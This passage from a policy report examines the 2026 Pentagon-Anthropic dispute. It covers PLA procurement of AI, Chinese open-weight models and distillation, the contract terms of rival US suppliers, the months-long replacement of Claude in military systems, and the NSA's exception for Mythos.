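| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

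The companies in the middle row won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90, the most of any state-owned enterprise. Among the companies with no reported state ownership, only iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition firm, won at least 20.

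McFaul and colleagues relied on what these nominally private companies report about themselves, and thought that many almost certainly had informal or hidden ties to the state. Two regional governments invested in one of the companies, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, which a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded in 2016. Tengden sold the PLA its TB-001 combat drone, one of the first complete military systems known to have come from outside the state-owned arms makers.

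The closest Chinese counterparts to Anthropic are the labs that train leading language models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. None of them is among the suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profiled, but the study ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous.

The 2,090 notices that listed a price add up to a small sum, $535.5 million over two years, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four American AI companies were worth up to $800 million. The Chinese figure leaves out all classified purchases, so it is a poor guide to total spending.

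The notices also cannot show whether any company refused, because each one lists only the winner and at most two other bidders, and a firm that objects to military work can choose not to bid. But 3,789 organisations appear in them as bidders, so the PLA has no shortage of willing suppliers. McFaul and colleagues attributed this to the rewards, since a public contract can lead to secret ones with higher profit margins, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies. A buyer with that many bidders rarely needs to compel anyone, and opponents of pressure make the same argument about the Pentagon.

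### What the PLA asks for

The second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. It focused on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to make deepfake videos from a library of material in at least ten languages.

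The PLA also publicly advertised for a tool to scan the posts of thousands of people on WeChat, Weibo and other Chinese services and to track who was gambling online or using a VPN to get around censorship. The targets may have been its own personnel, but this is close to the kind of analysis that Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to run on Americans.

Many of the requests gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues took the short deadlines and small budgets as signs of rapid experimentation. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They also could not tell whether any of the proposals had led to working products adopted by the PLA.

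The study also found that many PLA requests, though not all, require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which works against the PLA. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have bid for those contracts during the study period. The Pentagon, by contrast, has a unit dedicated to bringing in start-ups.

### Models that anyone can download

The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without buying from the company. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese labs release open-weight models. A military unit or contractor can use one without the developer's consent or knowledge.

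In an investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with the 48 hours human planners would need. Reuters could not verify that claim or establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

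McFaul and Bresnick described later requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted to use DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

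A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Tenders that name DeepSeek's model do not establish whether the company provided that support, because any company able to install the model can fulfill them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) reports that private firms won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company that sells computers with Huawei chips.

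The PLA faces no company refusals over these models because Chinese labs publish the weights for anyone to download. The Pentagon has the same advantage, since it can download the same models or American open-weight ones. It could not get Claude this way, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

### Chinese firms that have set limits

To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 per cent.

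Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, Moonshot's limit is built into the model, so a PLA hacking unit that downloads Kimi gets the weaker version. But Moonshot published the weights in November, and a unit with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing knowledge back in. There is also no sign that Moonshot had the PLA in mind, or that the PLA had asked for the stronger version. The case shows that a Chinese lab can choose to limit a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show that a lab could refuse a request from the army.

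The robot maker Unitree made a promise closer to Anthropic's in October 2022, when it joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in an open letter pledging not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Reuters noted that Chinese state media have since published pictures of armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. Unitree did not answer questions about its work for the PLA. The pledge did not keep the robots out of military use, whether Unitree sold them to the army or the army got them through a dealer.

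### Distillation and American vendors' limits

Chinese developers may also have obtained some of the abilities of American models without permission through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026, in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. In September, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

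The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

McFaul and Bresnick noted that the PLA is adopting models that Chinese labs reportedly distilled from American ones. If those reports are right, the Chinese military may already benefit from work done at Anthropic or OpenAI without being subject to either company's terms. Usage restrictions bind only the customer that signs the contract, so Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon could not apply to the PLA.

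This asymmetry supports the rivalry argument. But removing Anthropic's limits from the Pentagon's contract would not stop any distillation. To stop it, the government needs help from the companies whose models others are copying, because they can see the suspicious queries. Anthropic said it had used such data to identify individual researchers at Chinese labs, which gives the government a reason to stay on working terms with Anthropic.

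The accusation drew criticism in China. ChinaTalk found several outlets calling it a case of "the thief crying thief", since Anthropic had trained its own models on text it took from the internet without permission. Emil Michael accused the company of hypocrisy on much the same grounds. The business site 36Kr thought Anthropic had timed the accusation to help it in its talks with the Pentagon. A columnist at Guancha, a nationalist news site, argued that Anthropic had made the case for open models by showing how closely it could watch its users.

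### What holds the PLA back

PLA researchers have doubts about the technology. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a study from the PLA's academy for artillery and air defence found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. The V3 model suited them better, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". Evaluations from defence research institutes found that response times varied and that the tests had used too few samples. Other Chinese analysts worried that nobody could trace how a model had reached a decision to kill, or say who was responsible for it.

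These are close to Amodei's two reasons for refusing fully autonomous weapons. The question is also open enough in China that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, has printed doubts about AI weapons. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who heads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote there in February 2025 that it was hard to say who should answer for an AI weapon's mistakes, and that keeping such weapons within human ethics was among the field's biggest challenges.

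The PLA also has trouble getting the best chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors to run research with DeepSeek and Qwen models, although the United States does not allow companies to export H100s to China. Reuters found that 35 patent applications from the PLA's defence university and seven sanctioned universities mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, while 15 mentioned Huawei's alternative. Zhu told Reuters that American restrictions had affected the military's AI research "to some degree". Nvidia disputes that the PLA depends on its products and says China has more than enough chips of its own for military purposes.

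The PLA is also short of data and experience. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul explained in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that military AI needs training material that is not on the internet, such as secret images of equipment and the signals that different radars give off. The PLA has fought little and lacks many of these data sets. China's leaders also distrust the judgement of the PLA's officers and hope that AI can make up for their inexperience. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* cautions, however, that centralised decision-making may limit what the PLA can gain from decision-support tools.

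The PLA answers to the Communist Party, which has more power over the military's technology than any vendor does. Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, in line with Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, even though PLA researchers keep asking for American chips. A commander can look for another supplier if a company refuses, but no supplier can help if the party rules out a whole class of product. Trump's order against Anthropic was the same kind of political decision, made by the government that the US military answers to.

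Russia has a clearer ban on refusals than China has in peacetime, but the ban has not solved its supply problems. A law of July 2022 forbids Russian companies to turn down contracts that the armed forces need for operations abroad. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported on its examination of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that uses AI to find targets. It found that the drone's computer was a Chinese board with an Nvidia processor. Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022, so Russia got the processor without the company's consent. Russia's legal power over its own companies had not given it a domestic substitute.

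### Whether pressure would close the gap

Even if no Chinese company ever refuses the PLA, the United States falls behind only if refusals by American companies slow its military down. Officials have not named an operation or programme that Anthropic's limits delayed.

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul are alarmed by China's progress, but they don't list vendors' limits among the causes of American slowness. They credit China's speed to short contracts, cheap experiments and subsidies for companies that adapt civilian products. They blame American delays on a purchasing process that moves "at a glacial pace", too little training for AI users, and systems that are not yet reliable enough for commanders to trust. They want the Pentagon to work more closely with leading AI labs and to hire the labs' engineers as well as license their models, so they found its breakdown with Anthropic concerning.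 Pressure may secure a contract, but it is a poor way to recruit engineers who want to help.

Probasco and colleagues support one part of the rivalry argument. They warned that the US military could have the best models and still not put AI to use faster than the PLA. If China can do more with weaker models, American officials are right to care about speed. But that does not mean they should start with the two uses Anthropic refused, especially when PLA researchers report trouble with one of them.

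Pei-Shiue Hsieh, an analyst at a defence research institute in Taiwan, made the best case that refusals could matter later, in an argument ChinaTalk translated. Hsieh wrote that principles such as "don't be evil" restrain only democracies, and compared the dispute to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. China never joined the treaty and built up a large force of such missiles while the Americans could not. Hsieh then imagined that Anthropic wins the dispute, the rest of Silicon Valley follows it out of defence work, and China gains an overwhelming lead in autonomous weapons.

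The comparison fails in one respect, because the treaty bound the whole United States, while Anthropic's contract restricted only the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with another company's model, and by late February xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Hsieh's scenario requires nearly every capable American firm to refuse at once, which was not the situation in 2026. If they did, the case for pressure, and perhaps even for compelled supply, would be much stronger.

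### The objection that pressure copies the rival

American officials have long warned other countries that Chinese technology is risky because Chinese law can force companies to help the state. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) found Chinese commentators making the same argument against American AI, asking why anyone should trust it if Washington can compel access to it. ChinaTalk also noted the irony that the US government, after years of warning that China would use AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, was threatening a company for refusing to allow those two uses.

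On this view, a government that forces its companies to serve the military gives up something it says sets it apart from China. A Taiwanese writer who uses the name Future Lin argued that this difference helps the United States attract the world's best AI researchers, because they could start a safety-minded company there without fearing that the government would use their work for something they considered harmful.

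Defenders of pressure can fairly answer that every state, including the United States, keeps some power to commandeer private companies for its defence. Rostoum pointed out that the US government already compels telecoms firms to help it spy on foreigners abroad, under a law that Congress must periodically renew, and that the Defense Production Act gives it further powers in a crisis. The United States differs in that its legislature defines these powers and its courts can check them. Anthropic criticised the government openly and sued it. A Chinese company that objected to a demand from the intelligence services would have much less legal protection, since it is unclear even when a failure to help counts as obstruction.

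This answer works for powers that Congress has granted and officials use lawfully. It works less well for threats such as Hegseth's ultimatum, and for punishments announced before officials have justified them. A company can challenge such a step in court, but it has to survive until the court rules, and other companies may give in without suing. The more the government relies on companies' fear of punishment, the closer it comes to the vague duties in China's intelligence law, which also work without anyone testing them in court.

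Some Taiwanese commentators replied more bluntly that a country facing China cannot defer to Anthropic's scruples. They have more at stake than most, since a war with China would probably begin in Taiwan. But they assume that the refusals weaken the United States militarily, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

Several Chinese writers took the dispute as proof that their own system had always been more honest. The business outlet TMTPost wrote that advanced AI had never had a "neutral zone" and that power would crush idealists like Anthropic. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese scholar, said "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the US government's interests. The Atlantic Council cautioned that Beijing gains from making American policy look chaotic, so Chinese media would probably have drawn a similar lesson from almost any outcome.

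A column from Guancha's Xinzhi Observatory instead defended Anthropic's consistency, arguing that the company feared powerful AI in anyone's hands and had set limits on both China and the Pentagon. Weijin Research, an independent Chinese firm, had earlier described Anthropic's caution as a commercial strength that won it business from companies and governments. After the blacklisting, Weijin asked whether any US technology company was truly safe. Foreign customers may start to ask the same question, but neither ChinaTalk nor the Atlantic Council named one that had dropped an American supplier because of the dispute.

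## Rival suppliers and the removal of Claude from military systems

In February 2026 four companies supplied the Pentagon with leading AI models, but only Anthropic's ran on its classified networks. Palantir provided Claude there, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. The three rivals had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the unclassified work. This was a small concession, because staff there would mostly use the models to make slides a bit faster, one person told Axios. The "all lawful uses" clause matters much more on the classified networks, where the military plans operations and studies intelligence and where the Pentagon had no other supplier.

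One official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Another said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the Pentagon might sever the partnership, but that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". At least one official saw the trouble of switching as a reason to punish the company. *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes a defence official who said that disentangling Anthropic's tools would be a great nuisance and that the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

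Fattahi had estimated that certifying another model would take 6 to 18 months. Three weeks after the blacklisting, Capacity reported in *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) that military users of Claude also thought it might take as long as 18 months.

### The new suppliers and their terms

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms first. A senior administration official told Axios in February that one of the three rivals was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and a person familiar with the talks said it was xAI. The company then signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. Under the "all lawful use" standard, xAI adds no limit of its own on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government decides what the law allows.

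xAI was also willing to work on the kind of weapon that worried Anthropic. It entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI took part only to translate voice commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. But people familiar with Grok doubted that it could do everything Claude did, as ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* noted. When the ultimatum to Anthropic ran out on 27 February, the Pentagon therefore had a willing supplier whose model might not be good enough.

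OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work hours after Trump and Hegseth posted their orders. It declared three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two look the same as the limits Anthropic had just lost its contract over. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* called it perplexing that OpenAI could present them as part of a successful deal.

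The two companies had asked for different things, however. Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid the two uses whether or not the law allowed them. OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, to operational requirements and to established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI relies on other means to protect its red lines. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company says that it is "confident" neither use can happen, and gives these reasons:

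- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", meaning computers out in the field, such as one on board a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own filters on the system and can update them. It does not supply a version with the safeguards taken out.
- OpenAI staff remain involved in the work.
- Existing law and policy already restrict both uses.

The first of these is a real obstacle to an autonomous drone that must keep choosing targets after it loses contact with its base, but less of an obstacle to a system in which a model in a data centre picks the targets and sends them to weapons elsewhere. The last reason is weak when applied to surveillance, because Amodei complained that existing law permits it.

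OpenAI soon faced that complaint itself, as critics said the wording of its deal left room for mass surveillance. Notebookcheck reported that by 2 March Altman had told staff the company was working with the Pentagon to "make some additions". Altman said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon was willing to reopen the wording on surveillance for OpenAI in the same week that it formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It seems to have objected less to the subject of the restriction than to Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" as the general rule.

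| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Contract forbids mass surveillance, even if lawful | Contract forbids fully autonomous weapons | The contract, for these two uses |
| xAI | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the law allows | The government |
| OpenAI | "Red line" under an "all lawful purposes" clause, with later additions | "Red line", with models kept in the cloud | The government, though OpenAI runs the filters |

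OpenAI's terms are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's complaint about a vendor veto. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits once the military had installed Claude, whereas OpenAI has some because it runs the filters and the cloud service. If the Pentagon feared that a company might interrupt an operation, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI may have increased that risk. OpenAI said that its contract offered better guarantees than earlier agreements, which is plausible for technical enforcement.

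Duffy pointed to a line in OpenAI's published answers saying that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms but did not expect that to happen. Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away. A right to terminate is worth less to a company that has just seen the government blacklist a competitor for standing by its terms. OpenAI was aware of this, or at least uneasy about it. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and said it hoped more labs would consider the deal it had signed.

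Google was the next company to reach a classified agreement, which news outlets reported on 28 April. In February, officials had told Axios they were confident that Google and OpenAI would accept "all lawful use", but people closer to the companies said this was much less clear. Google had reason to fear a revolt among its engineers, who had forced it out of a Pentagon project in 2018. Officials also said in February that they would not compromise on the clause with any company. If they kept to that, Google accepted that the government decides which uses are allowed, within the law.

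By the end of May, eight AI companies had agreements with the Pentagon, but not all of them offered a substitute for Claude. In an October interview reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, listed the military's models as those of xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Open-weight models are useful to a buyer worried about vendor vetoes, but even without them, the number of firms supplying leading models for classified work had risen from one to three.

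### What it took to replace Claude

After an agreement is signed, a new model still has to be built into existing military software. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained many prompts and automated workflows that its developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software, a person familiar with the matter said in a report carried by Air Force Times. Its Maven contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, so the company had a strong financial reason to make the change quickly.

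A Pentagon technologist said in the same report that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build their workflows. Developers were frustrated that they would lose the AI agents they had made, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of tasks.

Besides the expense, replacing Claude carries a risk that staff will miss the new model's mistakes. People who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong and what to check. Kahn, a researcher who studies how people come to rely too heavily on machines, told Scientific American that this risk might rise slightly in the early stages of a change, as staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most expert users, who had built the most elaborate workflows, would be the most exposed. With the United States at war, a missed mistake could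 mean a bad target in Maven, rather than just the poor summary it might produce in an office.

A military that had built its workflows around Gemini instead of Claude would face the same difficulties if it left Google. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's wish to use several models at once. Michael made that argument to reporters in September, saying that whatever one thought of the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

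A system that lets users change models also makes it easier to drop any one of them. Sankar said that people who build applications on Palantir's software now choose which model to use. If that works as described, a future vendor that insists on a restriction will have far less leverage over the Pentagon than Anthropic had in February, and the Pentagon will have less reason to punish it.

### The removal order and the war in Iran

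The United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of the blacklisting, while Claude was still in use inside Maven. McNamee, in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, summarised Washington Post reporting that Maven was using a vast amount of classified data to suggest targets and rank them by priority. Two people told the newspaper that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) focuses on the contradiction between the ban and the continued use, but Trump had given the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, so it was still following his orders.

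MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Counted from the formal designation in early March, that period ended around the start of September.

The removal began slowly. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The first replacements included OpenAI models that the government reached through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Some parts of the military moved faster. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in their version of Maven (*US Marine Corps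 will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

In early June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements across its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). By August officials said that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that once used Claude had changed to other models, and that Maven no longer used it. But on 10 September Michael put the figure at about 90 per cent (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The earlier officials had either rounded up or counted something different. On Michael's figure, the Pentagon missed its own deadline by a few weeks for about a tenth of the work.

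The Pentagon took about six months to replace most of its use of Claude and perhaps seven to finish. That is at the short end of Fattahi's range and well under the 18 months that some users feared. Sankar told CBS on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" and that there had been no operational impact.

Sankar and Michael both have a stake in the matter. Palantir sells software that lets customers switch models, and Sankar said in the same interview that this feature was driving the company's commercial growth. Michael wrote the case for the blacklisting. He told reporters that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. That may well be true, since he was comparing new models with an older one, but neither man offered measurements. Nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether analysts using Maven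 made more mistakes during the change.

One official, however, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude, which the official pays for at home, produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil rather than the models replacing Claude, because the platform did not let users build agents or connect a model to their inbox. A better model would not remove those limits, which slowed this official's work far more than any vendor's restriction could have.

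Removing Claude from the defence industry was harder than removing it from the military. In March Microsoft asked for a pause in the designation to avoid hampering soldiers, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Hundreds of companies that did business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon did not know what they had to do. In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk all their business with the Pentagon.

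Within a month the Air Force told the same companies to "stand by". *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes the new message, which said contractors did not have to remove the products "at this time" and warned that the guidance might change again with the litigation. A Pentagon official insisted that the pause was temporary and the order to purge Anthropic absolute. The article presents the reversal as a sign of Hegseth's dilemma in trying to punish a company whose products were deeply embedded in the defence industry without harming the military. The wording of the message also fits a simpler explanation, that the Air Force was waiting for the courts.

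Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, expected "minimal impacts" from a ban on Claude because it did not rely on a single language model for any part of its work. This is the best evidence from a contractor that competition makes replacement easy, but it applies less to firms that had built their tools around Claude. Contractors also have a strong incentive to sound untroubled when their biggest customer has given an order, and most would not discuss the matter.

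If Michael and Sankar are right, the Pentagon no longer depended on Claude by December 2026. The designation was still in force, and a federal appeals court had upheld the blacklisting in September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). Elsewhere in the government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" in early September, explaining that the company had done what the administration asked. Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). When asked in May whether Anthropic could do anything to win back the department's favour, Michael had answered "not at the Department of War".

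### The exception for Mythos

In April, less than two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The Pentagon had barred itself from buying what might be the most powerful new cyberweapon in the world. "Panic set in," a former official told The New York Times, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted.

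The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the military's networks, kept using Anthropic's products anyway. Officials described its use of Mythos as "experimental". The NSA was using the model to test the Pentagon's defences and look for weak points in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon still did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code.

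Anthropic seems to have helped the NSA use Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations. About six of its engineers were working inside the agency, according to a report described in Ferreira (2026), *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Officials who believed the government lawyers' warnings about sabotage would probably not have allowed this. The work also did not conflict with Anthropic's two limits. Its policy for the Pentagon's partners already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the company and the government did not disagree about this use.

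Civilian agencies also wanted Mythos, but in June they were still waiting for the White House to tell them whether and how they could use it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Michael had warned for months that a vendor might cut off the military, but in this case the government restricted access for one of its own intelligence agencies. By late August, the NSA's deputy director was asking for access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

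Rivals could replace Claude for analysing intelligence and ranking targets, where several models were good enough, but in the spring and summer of 2026 no company offered the NSA an equivalent to Anthropic's Mythos that it was content to use instead. The leading model in a field can change every month, which was Michael's reason for having several suppliers. It is also a reason not to exclude any supplier permanently, because sooner or later the excluded company will have the model the military most wants. The Pentagon dealt with this problem by not applying its own rule to the NSA.

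### Whether losing Claude helped China

After the blacklisting, critics could argue that pressuring vendors might hurt the US in its rivalry with China. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the US military's great advantage over China's is its experience of real operations, and that using AI in Venezuela and Iran had added to it. If the dispute made it harder for the military to get the best AI, he said, it could undermine the benefits of that experience. For most work, the dispute didn't make the best AI harder to get, because the military kept Claude through the first months of the war and then moved to models that its officials say are as good or better. It nearly did for cyber operations, but the NSA's exception prevented that.

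Duffy argued more broadly that while Washington was attacking one of its own leading AI companies, Chinese labs had released five major models in a single month. The models, from Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Moonshot, could do much of what Claude and ChatGPT do at a fraction of the price, and most were easy for anyone to download and adapt. Zhipu had trained its model, GLM-5, entirely on Huawei chips. Yet the government had not designated any Chinese AI firm a supply chain risk, so for an American defence contractor, using Claude had become legally riskier relative to using a Chinese model.

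The last point is a good criticism of inconsistent American policy, but the list of releases proves less. The Chinese labs had trained those models before the blacklisting, so they would have appeared in February whatever Hegseth did. The releases show that China is a serious competitor, which both sides in the dispute already believed. To show that China gained, one would need evidence that the dispute slowed the US military or Anthropic, or led customers to switch to Chinese models.

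The first of these is the only one that concerns military systems directly. American experts put China about six months behind in the most advanced models, or perhaps less. If the Pentagon had obeyed Trump's word "immediately" and switched off Claude on 27 February, it would have had no proven model on its classified networks for months, until a rival's was ready. By a rough calculation, that gap could have cancelled much of the American lead in military use while it lasted, starting in the first week of a war. The six-month phase-out avoided this but left a supposed security risk in charge of ranking targets, which suggests that the Pentagon did not take the risk very seriously.

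The removal did other harm that is hard to measure. Palantir's engineers spent months rebuilding Maven when they could have been improving it, and contractors prepared for a purge that the Air Force then put on hold. Officials say that the military never lost access to the most advanced AI. One said that the Pentagon had recently put a version of Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release, far faster than the 30 days that Hegseth's memorandum called for. If the Pentagon can do this regularly, having more suppliers may have made it faster, and the disruption would have been partly worth it. But the Pentagon could have added Google and OpenAI while keeping Anthropic, and Michael was already negotiating with both before the ultimatum.

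The blacklisting could have helped China's military, as critics said, but on this evidence it probably did little to help in 2026. Any critics who thought Claude was irreplaceable were mistaken.

### Was coercion necessary?

By the time Hegseth's deadline passed, the Pentagon could have got what it wanted by ordinary means. xAI had accepted "all lawful uses", and OpenAI was hours from signing. Anthropic had offered to keep Claude running on the existing terms until another company was ready, so the Pentagon did not need compulsion to prevent a gap in service. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued in *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) that a buyer that finds a contract unacceptable can look for another, and that this "seems to be exactly what has happened here". The designation did not increase the supply of models, and the transition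 took about as long as it would have if the Pentagon had cancelled the contract with a six-month handover.

Coercion did not achieve its first purpose, which was to change Anthropic's mind. Lutnick's remark that the company had "done what we asked" might suggest that it gave in, but Michael was still calling it a supply chain risk the next day. He would have had no reason to if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

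The effect on the other companies is harder to judge. An official told Axios that the fight helped set the tone for the talks with them, and the sequence of events fits that. OpenAI said in February that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, and it signed one on the night of the blacklisting. Google, whose position was uncertain, signed within about two months. But xAI had agreed before anyone was punished, and OpenAI and Google also had a simpler motive, since the government had just removed their strongest competitor from a growing market. OpenAI also got its red lines into the deal and then got additions to it, which a company frightened into submission would probably not have asked for. Some in the defence industry thought the Pentagon had been too mild. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, told Axios that he would have reacted even more forcefully.

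Competition did make coercion practical. Claude was initially the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon could not carry out its threat immediately and had to give itself six months. As rivals' models arrived, it could enforce the ban in one system after another. It never fully enforced the ban at the NSA, where it had no good substitute for Mythos. The government could therefore punish Anthropic only where it could just as easily have bought from another supplier.

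## What the blacklisting cost Anthropic and other AI firms

Opponents of pressure say that losing the Pentagon's business is penalty enough for a vendor that refuses the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's results in 2026 are an imperfect test of that claim, because the dispute affected its revenue in several ways at once. The Pentagon moved its spending to other suppliers, other customers left or hesitated because the government had warned them off, and some people became customers because they approved of what Anthropic had done. The competition argument relies only on the loss of the Pentagon's own business.

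### The lost contract and the larger threat

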